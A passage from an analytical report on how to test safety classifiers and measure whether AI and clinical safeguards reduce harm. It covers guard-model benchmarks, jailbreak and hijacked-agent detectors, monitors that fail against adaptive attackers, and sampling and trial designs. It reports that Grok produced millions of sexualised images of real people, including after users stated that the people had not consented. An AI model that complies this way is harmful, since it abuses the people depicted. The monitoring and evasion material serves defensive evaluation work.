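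The increases in resuscitation calls and kidney treatment are harder to explain given that deaths fell. Sensible Medicine attributes them to overtreatment. Alternatively, the adjustment may not have fully accounted for how ill the later patients were. In that case, the alarm caused less harm than the table suggests and may have prevented more deaths.

### A simple rule with a response attached

The alerts in SCREEN probably saved lives, though fewer than the trial's headline result implies. They relied on qSOFA, a fairly weak detector. Wong and colleagues report that even the second version of Epic's model is better at predicting which patients will develop sepsis, but there is no evidence on whether it reduces deaths.

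According to NEJM Journal Watch, each alert in SCREEN went to both the patient's nurse and physician, who had training and were expected to acknowledge and document it. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them, and physicians for 72%. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* reports that physicians assessed the patient for sepsis after only about a third of alerts. Even so, the response was much better than at the hospital system where staff acknowledged 13% of Epic's alerts.

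Hospitals can also have an alarm call for help without waiting for staff to decide. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of one such alarm, which calls an emergency team when a patient seems to be deteriorating from any cause. Mortality was lower with the automatic calls, and the team went out more often. This study wasn't randomised either, so other improvements at the hospital could explain part of the result.

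### Trials with less to show

A good response to an alarm can't help much if staff would have treated the patients anyway. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a stepped-wedge trial in four children's emergency departments. A machine learning model predicted which children would go into septic shock, a severe stage of sepsis, so that doctors could treat them before it began. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors treated about 39% of the children early whether or not they could see the alerts.

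This is a real null result, but not a very precise one, because with 1,331 visits chance could hide a difference of five percentage points or more. The result also doesn't show whether the model failed to find the right children, or whether doctors ignored it or had already noticed the same children.

A machine learning alarm did speed up treatment in a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alarm, compared with about 60% without it. Faster antibiotics should save some lives, but these figures measure how quickly patients were treated, not how many survived. Only three of the review's eleven studies looked at anything beyond accuracy.

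The University of Maryland, Baltimore is running another, larger stepped-wedge trial, the *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial*, with a planned enrolment of 150,000 patients. It tests a machine-made score for the risk of sepsis in the next four hours, together with a second score for general deterioration.

### What is easier in a hospital

Sepsis patients don't try to evade the alarm. Lowering its threshold doesn't change their symptoms, whereas a fraudster can add background music to a cloned voice to avoid detection, and a student can buy a humanizer to disguise AI-written text. A sepsis alarm can still become less accurate when the patients change, as they did in the pandemic.

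Hospitals also have much better coverage because they can score every patient on a ward, and preventing a death there doesn't move the harm to another platform. SCREEN counted deaths from all causes, so it would have included a patient who was saved from sepsis but died of something else the following week while still in hospital.

Above all, the hospital records a death whether or not the alarm went off, so researchers can count the harm without first having to detect it. An AI company can't do this for fraud or grooming that its classifier missed. Deaths on these wards were also common enough that a trial of about 60,000 people could detect a change of half a percentage point. The suicide programme for American veterans had equally reliable death records, but too few deaths to give a clear answer.

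## Designing tests that predict performance in use

Most operators of safety classifiers can't count the harm their tool missed, as hospitals can with sepsis deaths, so they depend more on tests.

A test can predict a classifier's recall in use only if its harmful items resemble the ones the classifier will process. Predicting the false positive rate requires harmless items that resemble ordinary traffic. The labels also have to follow the operator's rules, and the test has to be run at the threshold the operator will use.

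### What 210 benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. Many of these test chatbots and other AI models rather than the classifiers that guard them, but the same weaknesses can affect both. In 81% of the benchmarks, the designers tested only for risks they already knew about, for example with a fixed list of forbidden requests. A good result on such a list is weak evidence of good performance on other requests.

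Of the benchmarks, 79% score responses mainly or entirely as pass or fail, so an insult can count the same as instructions for a bomb. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In 68%, the test is a single question and answer, which would miss a chatbot that behaves well at first and badly after an hour. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

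### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

A 5% failure rate matters more for something a million people ask than for something a hundred people ask. Yu and colleagues therefore propose this estimate:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of a category's test requests that the chatbot refuses, and prevalence here is the category's share of real requests. For a classifier, the equivalent is (1 − recall) × base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful and gets through.

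The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the formula's results for two older chatbots.

| Category | Share of real requests | Claude 3 Haiku: not refused | Per million requests | DBRX: not refused | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 11 | 72.2% | 361 |
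| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 4.9% | 69 | 59.3% | 830 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 15.2% | 1,200 | 83.9% | 6,630 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 19.4% | 11,500 | 61.5% | 36,500 |

DBRX fails most often on violence, followed by self-harm. After weighting, sexual content ranks worst and self-harm ranks last. Weighting doesn't change the order for Claude 3 Haiku, but it widens the gap between sexual content and violence from less than a third to almost tenfold.

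A shorter table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, and their results too, so violence appears to be the larger problem. With the swapped rates, the formula would give about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, not the printed 0.0115 and 0.0012. The full table in the appendix has the correct rates, and its results follow from the formula. The formula gives a higher result for sexual content with either set of rates.

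The weighted ranking still doesn't measure harm. Much of the sexual content may be fiction that hurts nobody, while one answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. Rare but severe categories therefore need their own figures. Ovalle and colleagues report that, at a 5% false positive rate, the classifier Iris caught 78.6% of all harmful requests but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. The weighting formula also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, and that WildChat's users resemble everyone else.

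A chatbot's popularity also affects estimates of the total harm it might cause. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. A ChatGPT model and a Claude model both gave replies below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for the ChatGPT model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden estimate is useful to a health ministry deciding where to look first, but it doesn't help a parent choose a chatbot.

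Adding severity to the formula is possible but very uncertain. For a chatbot with 1,000 daily users, Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of copyright violations by multiplying five numbers:

- a 0.6% failure rate
- a 1% share of relevant requests
- a 0.2% chance of legal action
- 3.65 million requests a year
- damages of $31,591

The result is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. But the $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to rare, huge awards. The spread they publish suggests that the ordinary average is more than ten times higher, and the expected cost would rise in proportion.

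### Holding out whole datasets

Weighting doesn't help if the measured failure rate is wrong for real requests. In Fomin's tests on 18 datasets of prompts, a random split inflated AUC by 8.4 points compared with holding out whole datasets.

Suppose a dataset contains office e-mails, all harmless, and posts from a hacking forum, all malicious. A random split puts some of the e-mails in the training data and the rest in the test. The classifier can learn that a greeting and a signature mean "harmless", which works on the test because the e-mails there have them too. It then fails when someone sends an attack by e-mail. If the developer holds out all the e-mails, the classifier can't learn that shortcut from them.

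The effect on individual datasets can be much larger than 8.4 points. On the harmless e-mails in the Enron dataset, Fomin's classifier had a false positive rate of 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron e-mails and 17.4% when it hadn't. An operator who relied on the ordinary test would have hired far too few reviewers. On Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, recall fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it.

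Datasets with only one kind of prompt make the shortcut easy, but they explain only part of the gap. The gap was still 12.5 points among datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources, and none closed the gap.

Holding out a dataset gives a better forecast, but the forecast will still be too optimistic if all 18 datasets share a quirk that real traffic lacks, or too pessimistic if the held-out data are stranger than real traffic.

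Test designers can also measure the effects of style and content separately. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, each asked both plainly and in the style of a jailbreak. It reports that some commercial tools flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it was written like a jailbreak, yet often missed clearly dangerous questions. A test without the disguised harmless requests would have counted the tools' reaction to style as an ability to detect harm.

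### Comparing guard models

Guard models are classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open-source guard models on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. Recall, the share of unsafe texts a model caught, ranged from 84% for Qwen Guard to 16% for MetaHateBERT, which its developers built only to detect hate speech. The largest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, caught 25%.

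Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. But Qwen Guard's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 46% of the safe texts. At those rates, if one text in 1,000 were unsafe, only about one in 550 flags would be correct.

The ranking partly depends on where each developer set the threshold. Qwen Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have been 47%, and it would have ranked tenth instead of first. Comparing the models at the same false positive rate avoids this problem.

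The 46% figure may be a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary chats. All the safe texts came from one collection, and the researchers labelled them using another program's toxicity scores, with a cut-off of 0.5. Raising that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers Qwen Guard's precision from 97% to 34%, even though the model flags the same texts.

### Six rules for a better test

The test data should be newer than the training data, because attackers change their methods and old test items can end up in training sets. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on one month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models. The best one classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly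 but 33.8% of new ones, although the new ones were probably also harder.

A detector can fail on new data for reasons other than memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and an F1 of 0 on unseen prompts, and attributes the drop to memorisation. But the detector's developers built it to find instructions hidden in other material, and Fomin found that it caught no openly harmful requests. It may have failed on the unseen prompts because they tested a task it wasn't built for.

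Developers should fix the threshold before they see the test results, because operators will have to choose one without knowing the correct labels, as the tests of voice deepfake detectors showed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, fixed thresholds in advance for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold using one set of prompts and measured errors on others, including much longer prompts. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on the long ones, and tuning the threshold on the long prompts might have hidden part of the problem.

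Precision is only informative at a realistic base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers tools that detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of cases were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. A realistic base rate can also change which tool looks best. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of AI-image detectors looked better than a single detector on the benchmark, but if 1% of images were fake, its precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector. Operators rarely know the exact base rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates.

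The choice of harmful test items also matters, because a filter adds little when the chatbot would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested a guard model on 105 harmful requests that a chatbot had answered. At a 1% false positive rate on real conversations, the guard caught 24% of the harmful requests. After extra training, two versions of the guard caught 88% and 89%.

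Testing a filter against deliberate misuse also requires testers who adapt, because someone whose request fails will try another, and a fixed list of prompts doesn't include that response. Kramár and colleagues improved their classifiers' performance on several kinds of unfamiliar data, but this did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted. The test report should state how long testers tried and what feedback they got, since an afternoon without a successful attack is weak evidence that the filter works.

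Finally, operators should retest a classifier whenever the underlying language model changes. Many lightweight classifiers take as input the numbers a language model uses to represent a text, and an update can change those numbers. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to these numbers without changing the classifier. AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

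The noise that Sahoo and colleagues added comes to about 60% of the representation's length. They describe it as tiny, at 2% of the representation's size, but they added that much to each of 896 numbers (0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6). They also didn't test a real update. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier's confidence is a poor warning sign of failure, but it doesn't show that ordinary updates break classifiers. A retest on a few thousand labelled items still takes little enough work to be worth doing after an update.

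### Private conversations and old data

Operators can follow these rules even though realistic data are private and soon out of date. Companies can't publish their users' conversations, but a test doesn't have to be public to be useful. People may be asking about other things by the time someone has labelled the conversations, so an operator can draw a new sample every month.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. The same AI grader counted violations in these replies and, after the release, in real use. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.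 This comparison covers only disallowed content.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast actual rates no better than the simple assumption that nothing would change, partly because many rates hardly moved. One kind of misbehaviour turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Using the same grader before and after also means that its consistent mistakes don't show up as forecasting errors.

Old public conversations can substitute for recent private ones, though the forecasts are less accurate. Forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent private conversations, and by 2.44 with WildChat, which is two to three years old. Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts without access to a company's records.

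An operator can use recent traffic to estimate a classifier's recall in the field, meaning the share of harmful messages it catches. Suppose the classifier flags 2,000 of a million messages, and reviewers find that 600 of those are harmful. They also read 10,000 random unflagged messages and find two harmful ones. That suggests about 200 misses and a recall of 75%. But because the estimate of misses rests on only two cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 96%. Reviewers could usually narrow that range by reading more messages that scored just below the threshold and correcting for the uneven sampling.

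Tests still cannot reliably detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Testing the response as well

A test that perfectly predicted recall and false positives would still not measure what happens after a flag. Operators can test part of this by sending staged cases through the whole process, as the people who opened teenage ChatGPT accounts did. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* argues for judging a defence by the attacks it prevents, not only by the fake clips it detects. A bank could stage calls with cloned voices and count how often its staff phone the customer back before moving money.

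A staged exercise gives a reasonable estimate of the action rate if the staff don't know about it. It is much less useful for estimating the effect of the action, because an actor playing a customer has no savings to lose and hasn't spent weeks trusting the fraudster. It can't measure displacement at all, because a real fraudster who fails at one bank may give up or call another, and the operator can't find out which before the tool is in use.

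## Measuring whether harm fell

Once a tool is running, its operator can sample what users see, withhold the tool from some users, stage harmful events, or work backwards from known victims. Outsiders can count what is publicly visible. These methods test different parts of the process by which the tool prevents harm, and they are prone to different errors.

### Sampling what people see

YouTube's violative view rate is the percentage of video views that go to videos that break its rules. It works like Facebook's prevalence figure but covers nearly all the rules at once. It excludes spam and livestreams.

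*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, explains how YouTube uses sampling to estimate the share of views that go to videos violating its policies. A classifier scores videos, and YouTube sorts views into five groups, four by score and one for videos without a score. Reviewers check a random sample of views from each group for violations. YouTube then multiplies each group's violation rate by its share of all views and adds up the results.

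The riskier groups make up a larger share of the sample than of the views. In Barnett's worked example, the lowest-risk group has 80% of the views but only about half the sample. Because reviewers also check views that the classifier scored as safe, the estimate is right on average even if the classifier is poor, though it is less precise.

With 4,000 sampled views a day, as in Barnett's example, the margin of error over a quarter is about 0.011 percentage points. YouTube reported a rate of 0.18% for early 2021, with a margin of 0.01 points, so a 20% fall would have been easy to detect.

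That margin accounts for sampling error but not, as YouTube acknowledges, for reviewers' mistakes, which matter a lot when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless view in 2,000 as a violation, they would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate, five times the published margin. Barnett thought such errors were probably uncommon, but he didn't evaluate the quality of the reviews.

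Changes to the rules also affect the rate. YouTube reports that stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025. The rate was 0.63–0.72% in late 2017, according to the NZ Herald, and by late 2020 it had fallen by nearly three quarters. Better classifiers may well explain much of the fall, but, as with Facebook's figures, there may be other causes.

A view sample therefore measures how much harmful content people still see after both detection and action. It requires access to all views and a steady supply of reviewers. It doesn't show whether the harm moved to another platform or how the content affected the people who watched it.

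### Withholding the tool from some users

A randomised holdout can measure the tool's effect on harm. The operator runs the tool for, say, 95% of users, leaves a random 5% without it, and compares how often the two groups come to harm. This tests field recall, the action rate and the effect of the action together. It requires that the operator can switch the tool off for individual users and can record harm equally completely in both groups.

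If the operator can't switch the tool off for individuals, it can launch the tool region by region in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did with their sepsis alarm. Comparing cases just above and below a threshold, as the Facebook comment study did, needs no holdout, but it measures the effect only on borderline cases.

Comparing people who have a filter with a holdout group who don't gives a misleading result when the two groups affect each other. Suppose scammers would normally rob 100 people in each of two equal groups. A filter saves 40 people in one group, and the scammers use the time to rob 20 more in the other. The comparison shows 60 victims against 120, so the filter seems to halve the harm, but total victims fell only from 200 to 180, a 10% drop. The comparison can also understate the filter's effect, because people without the filter benefit too if it gets scammers banned.

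Randomising whole regions reduces this problem, because fewer scammers work across the boundary between the groups. The drawback is that people in one region tend to meet the same scams, so they provide less independent evidence. Statisticians divide the number of people by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people per region and *ρ* is how alike people in the same region are, from 0 (no more alike than people from different regions) to 1 (identical). With 10,000 people per region and a *ρ* of only 0.001, the design effect is about 11. A million people would provide as much evidence as about 91,000 independent people.

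### Staging harmful events

In a seeded audit, testers send staged cases through the live system, as Indicator did with its AI-generated images. This measures recall and the action rate directly, but only for the cases the testers chose.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes a 2024 audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues that isolated the action rate. X removed none of the intimate images that the auditors reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported for breach of copyright. X could evidently take images down, so a better nudity detector would have done little for people who reported images of themselves.

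Seeded audits can't show how common a harm is, because the testers decide how many cases to send. They also overstate performance if the test cases are easier than real ones.

### Starting from the victims

Back-tracing starts with confirmed harms, such as frauds that victims reported to their banks. For each one, investigators check whether it passed through a system where the tool ran, whether the tool flagged it, and whether anyone acted in time. The Tumbler Ridge attack is one such case: there was a flag, but no one called the police in response. A few hundred cases would show which step fails most often. The method requires enough detail to match victims to accounts, and cooperation from banks, police forces or hospitals.

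Tracing back from victims tends to make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose scammers send 1,000 messages that would each cost somebody money. A filter flags 800 of them, and its warnings save 600 people. Of the 400 remaining victims, 200 had received a flagged message. Tracing back from these victims gives a recall of 50%, although the true figure is 80%, because the people the filter saved aren't among them. The method also can't count false flags, and is best for finding what to repair.

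### Counting Grok's images

Outsiders can count harms that happen in public. In late December 2025, many users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results as public replies. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

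Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) used an AI tool to classify a random sample. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) had Google's Gemini describe each image and checked 100 by hand.

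| Count | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |

Most of the difference between the results comes from who and what each group counted. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way, which is close to the Times's 41%.

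The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error is 0.7 percentage points, so chance has very little effect on the overall estimate. The estimate for images of children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images. The CCDH scaled these up to about 23,000 across X, but sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

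A larger problem is that the total of three million counts images, not abused people. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the CCDH didn't consider the users' prompts. An image of an invented woman in a bikini therefore counted the same as an altered photograph of a real one.

Estimates based on stricter definitions and partial data were far lower. The AI detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image per minute in the images it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator, while the CCDH's estimate works out at 190 sexualised images per minute. CIR's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images from a single day and found that 72% related to images of women. This sample helps describe the abuse, but it can't show how common abuse is because it included only abusive requests.

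### Counting again after the restrictions

On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

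This is good evidence of a sharp fall on X, since the same group used the same category before and after, but it's weaker evidence about the cause. Most of the fall seems to have come before the 14 January announcement, so X may have introduced safeguards earlier without saying so. The mix of users also changed, with verified users making 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

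Reporters who tested Grok themselves got a much worse result. In the second of two rounds, they still obtained sexualised images from 29 of 43 prompts, even when they told Grok that the people in the photographs hadn't consented (Malwarebytes summarises the test). Competing systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. The 67% success rate is compatible with AI Forensics' figure of below 10%, because the reporters counted only attempts to get sexualised images, while AI Forensics counted everything Grok posted, including harmless pictures.

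Fontana and colleagues made the most careful later count. From 19 February to 27 March they collected two million public Grok conversations, of which about 50,000 contained a Grok image that they could analyse. In 3.05% of those, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding users who seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the share to 2.94%.

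These figures don't show that the share fell from 53% to 3%, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people and have no figures from before the restrictions. Their estimate may also be too low. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person confirmed 1,526 of them. They think the model missed few cases because its recall was about 98% on a check of 200 conversations, but it had flagged half of those 200, compared with 5% of the full set. The recall figures imply that it missed about one case among the 100 unflagged conversations in the check. At that rate, it would have missed about 470 cases in the full set, and including them would raise the share to 4%. One miss is too few for a reliable estimate, so the true number could be much lower or several times higher.

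The number of public images seems to have fallen too. In Bouchaud's data from late December, at least a quarter of the messages to Grok asked for an image. In the later data, 2.5% of conversations contained one. The first figure counts requests and the second counts conversations with images, but that difference is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

The effect on private use is much less clear. The restrictions on X didn't cover Grok's own website and app. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. Nobody has published a comparable count from before the restrictions, so we can't tell how much of the abuse moved there from X. An image that stays private probably does less damage than one posted under the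 victim's photograph, but its maker can still share it elsewhere.

In the later data, nine users accounted for 20% of the confirmed cases. Banning them would have taken little effort and might have prevented those cases, provided the users didn't return on new accounts.

### How many people a trial needs

Whether a trial can detect a fall in harm depends mostly on how rare the harm is. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tool does nothing (the significance level). If harm strikes a share *p*₁ of people without the tool and *p*₂ with it, each group needs about this many people:

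*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula assumes that the harm is rare and that people's risks are independent. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, a 20% fall lowers the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00008, so *n* = 7.84 × 0.00018 / 0.00002², or about 3.5 million.

| Harm strikes | People per group to detect a 20% fall | To detect a 50% fall |
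|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 350,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 470,000 |
| 1 in a million | 350 million | 47 million |

In every row of the 20% column, about 350 people in the group without the tool come to harm. A trial needs to enroll enough people to produce enough harmful events. Running it for longer or choosing people at higher risk also produces more events.

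Enrolling people at higher risk in a trial matters most when a tool can reach only a few of the victims. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot's safeguards could prevent 2% of the suicides among its users, a one-year trial on ordinary users would need roughly 280 million people per group. A trial on users who have shown signs of suicidal planning would need far fewer people, because their risk is higher and the safeguards reach all of them.

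A sample may contain no harmful events even if the harm does occur. If a harm has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound for *p* of about 3/*n*. If a million sampled conversations contain no catastrophic answer, the true rate could still be about three in a million, or 3,000 such answers in a billion conversations.

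For attacks, the natural unit is a year, and there are few years of data. Five years without an AI-assisted biological attack are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 45%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 60%, but it's inaccurate when *n* is this small.) Almost everyone already believes the chance is lower than that, so the years without an attack add little information.

Trials can therefore show whether a tool reduces common harms, such as scam losses, abusive messages, views of hateful posts or deaths in hospital wards. They can probably also show whether it reduces suicide attempts, if a very large company limits the trial to users at risk. Trials can't show this for school shootings or biological attacks, so operators have to measure each step in preventing harm separately, for example by staging attempts or timing how long a flag takes to reach the police.

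Intermediate measures like these need their own justification. The veterans' programme reduced recorded suicide attempts without a detectable fall in deaths, so counting only attempts might have overstated its benefit. For grooming, the lack of records is a bigger obstacle than rarity, so repeated anonymous surveys of teenagers would help more than a larger trial.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks and to report on moderation every six months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company would publish its own reports twice a year to fit that schedule. The reports required under the Act must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. These indicators describe the classifier, and a platform can supply them without measuring any change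 in harm.

The EU's Digital Services Act allows outside researchers to measure whether harm fell. Article 40(12) gives them access to publicly available data for studying systemic risks. Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request internal data, including to assess the impact of a platform's safeguards. Data from a holdout or a sample of views could fall under Article 40(4), but the provision doesn't require platforms to run a holdout or sample views.

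A legal right to data doesn't guarantee that researchers will get it. X turned down Fontana and colleagues' request under Article 40(12) in late 2025. They collected the data through their own ten accounts, which they admit probably broke X's rules. That carries a legal risk, since Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

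The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, which the European Commission says should help detect risks early and ensure accountability. These reports could provide cases for back-tracing, but they can't give a harm rate because they leave out the people who used the system safely and the incidents nobody noticed.

This duty's practical start date is unclear. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act gives a start date of 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU laws already regulate. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says the delay covers duties in Chapter III of the act. Incident reporting is in Chapter IX, so its date apparently hasn't changed. But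 the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so a provider might argue that it has nothing to report until they apply. Most chatbots and content filters probably aren't high-risk systems anyway. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban includes systems that lack effective safeguards if their makers could reasonably foresee such images. A regulator could test the safeguards with a seeded audit like the reporters' prompts, without having to show that fewer people are being abused.

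California's law on companion chatbots, *CA SB243*, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version would instead have required operators to report how many times they had detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular independent audits.

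The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis, if the chatbot gains users, or if the operator lowers its threshold for referring them. The law doesn't require operators to report how many people called the helpline or later harmed themselves. Operators could easily add the number of users and the share who followed a link, which would make the reports much more useful.

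### Objections to measuring

The most serious objection to a holdout is that it deliberately leaves people unprotected. A holdout is wrong if the operator already knows that the tool works, so no one should switch off matching for known child abuse images to measure its effect. But often nobody knows whether a tool works, and it may also do harm through false flags. As with chatbots' crisis messages, the operator can also avoid withholding help by randomising a gradual launch or comparing two safe versions.

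Measurement can also invade people's privacy. Sampling public videos doesn't, but sampling private messages means that strangers read them. Operators can sample only users who have agreed, but people who hide abuse will probably refuse, so the sample will understate how much abuse there is.

Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. If each video takes two minutes to review, about 17 people can review 4,000 a day. A small company can't easily pay for that, but it could sample for one month a year, or share reviewers and methods with others.

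A company may also avoid estimating how much harm it misses because the estimate could leak. Facebook's internal estimate that it removed 3–5% of hate speech became a news story. Counts of enforcement activity are safer to publish. Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That count would rise if scammers placed more ads, and it doesn't show whether users lost less money. A law that required every large platform to publish the same outcome measure would remove much of the advantage of not measuring, because competitors would have to publish their results too.

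### A plan for a scam filter

Suppose a messaging app with 40 million users has built a filter that warns people about likely scams in messages from unknown senders. (All the numbers in this plan are invented.) In six months, 1 in 1,000 users loses money to a scam that begins on the app. Half of the victims tell their bank, so the recorded rate is 1 in 2,000. The recorded rate for all scams, including those that begin by phone or e-mail, is 1 in 500.

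The company hopes to cut losses from scams on the app by 20%. Detecting that would take about 700,000 people per group. But scammers may phone the people they can't reach on the app, so the trial also has to detect the change in losses from all scams. The same benefit would reduce those losses by only 5%. The company therefore uses about 3.1 million people per group, the number needed to detect a fall that small.

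| Question | Method | Expected numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Do losses from scams on the app fall? | 3.1 million random users get the filter now, another 3.1 million after six months | 1,550 recorded victims without the filter, 1,240 with it |
| Do scammers reach the same people another way? | Compare recorded losses from all scams in the two groups | 6,200 victims without the filter, 5,890 with it if no harm moves |
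| How many scam messages does it flag? | Reviewers label 2,000 random messages a day from users with the filter who have agreed | About 730 scams if 0.2% of messages are scams, enough to estimate recall to within 4 points |
| How often does it warn by mistake? | The same labelled messages | At most 1 false warning per 1,000 harmless messages |
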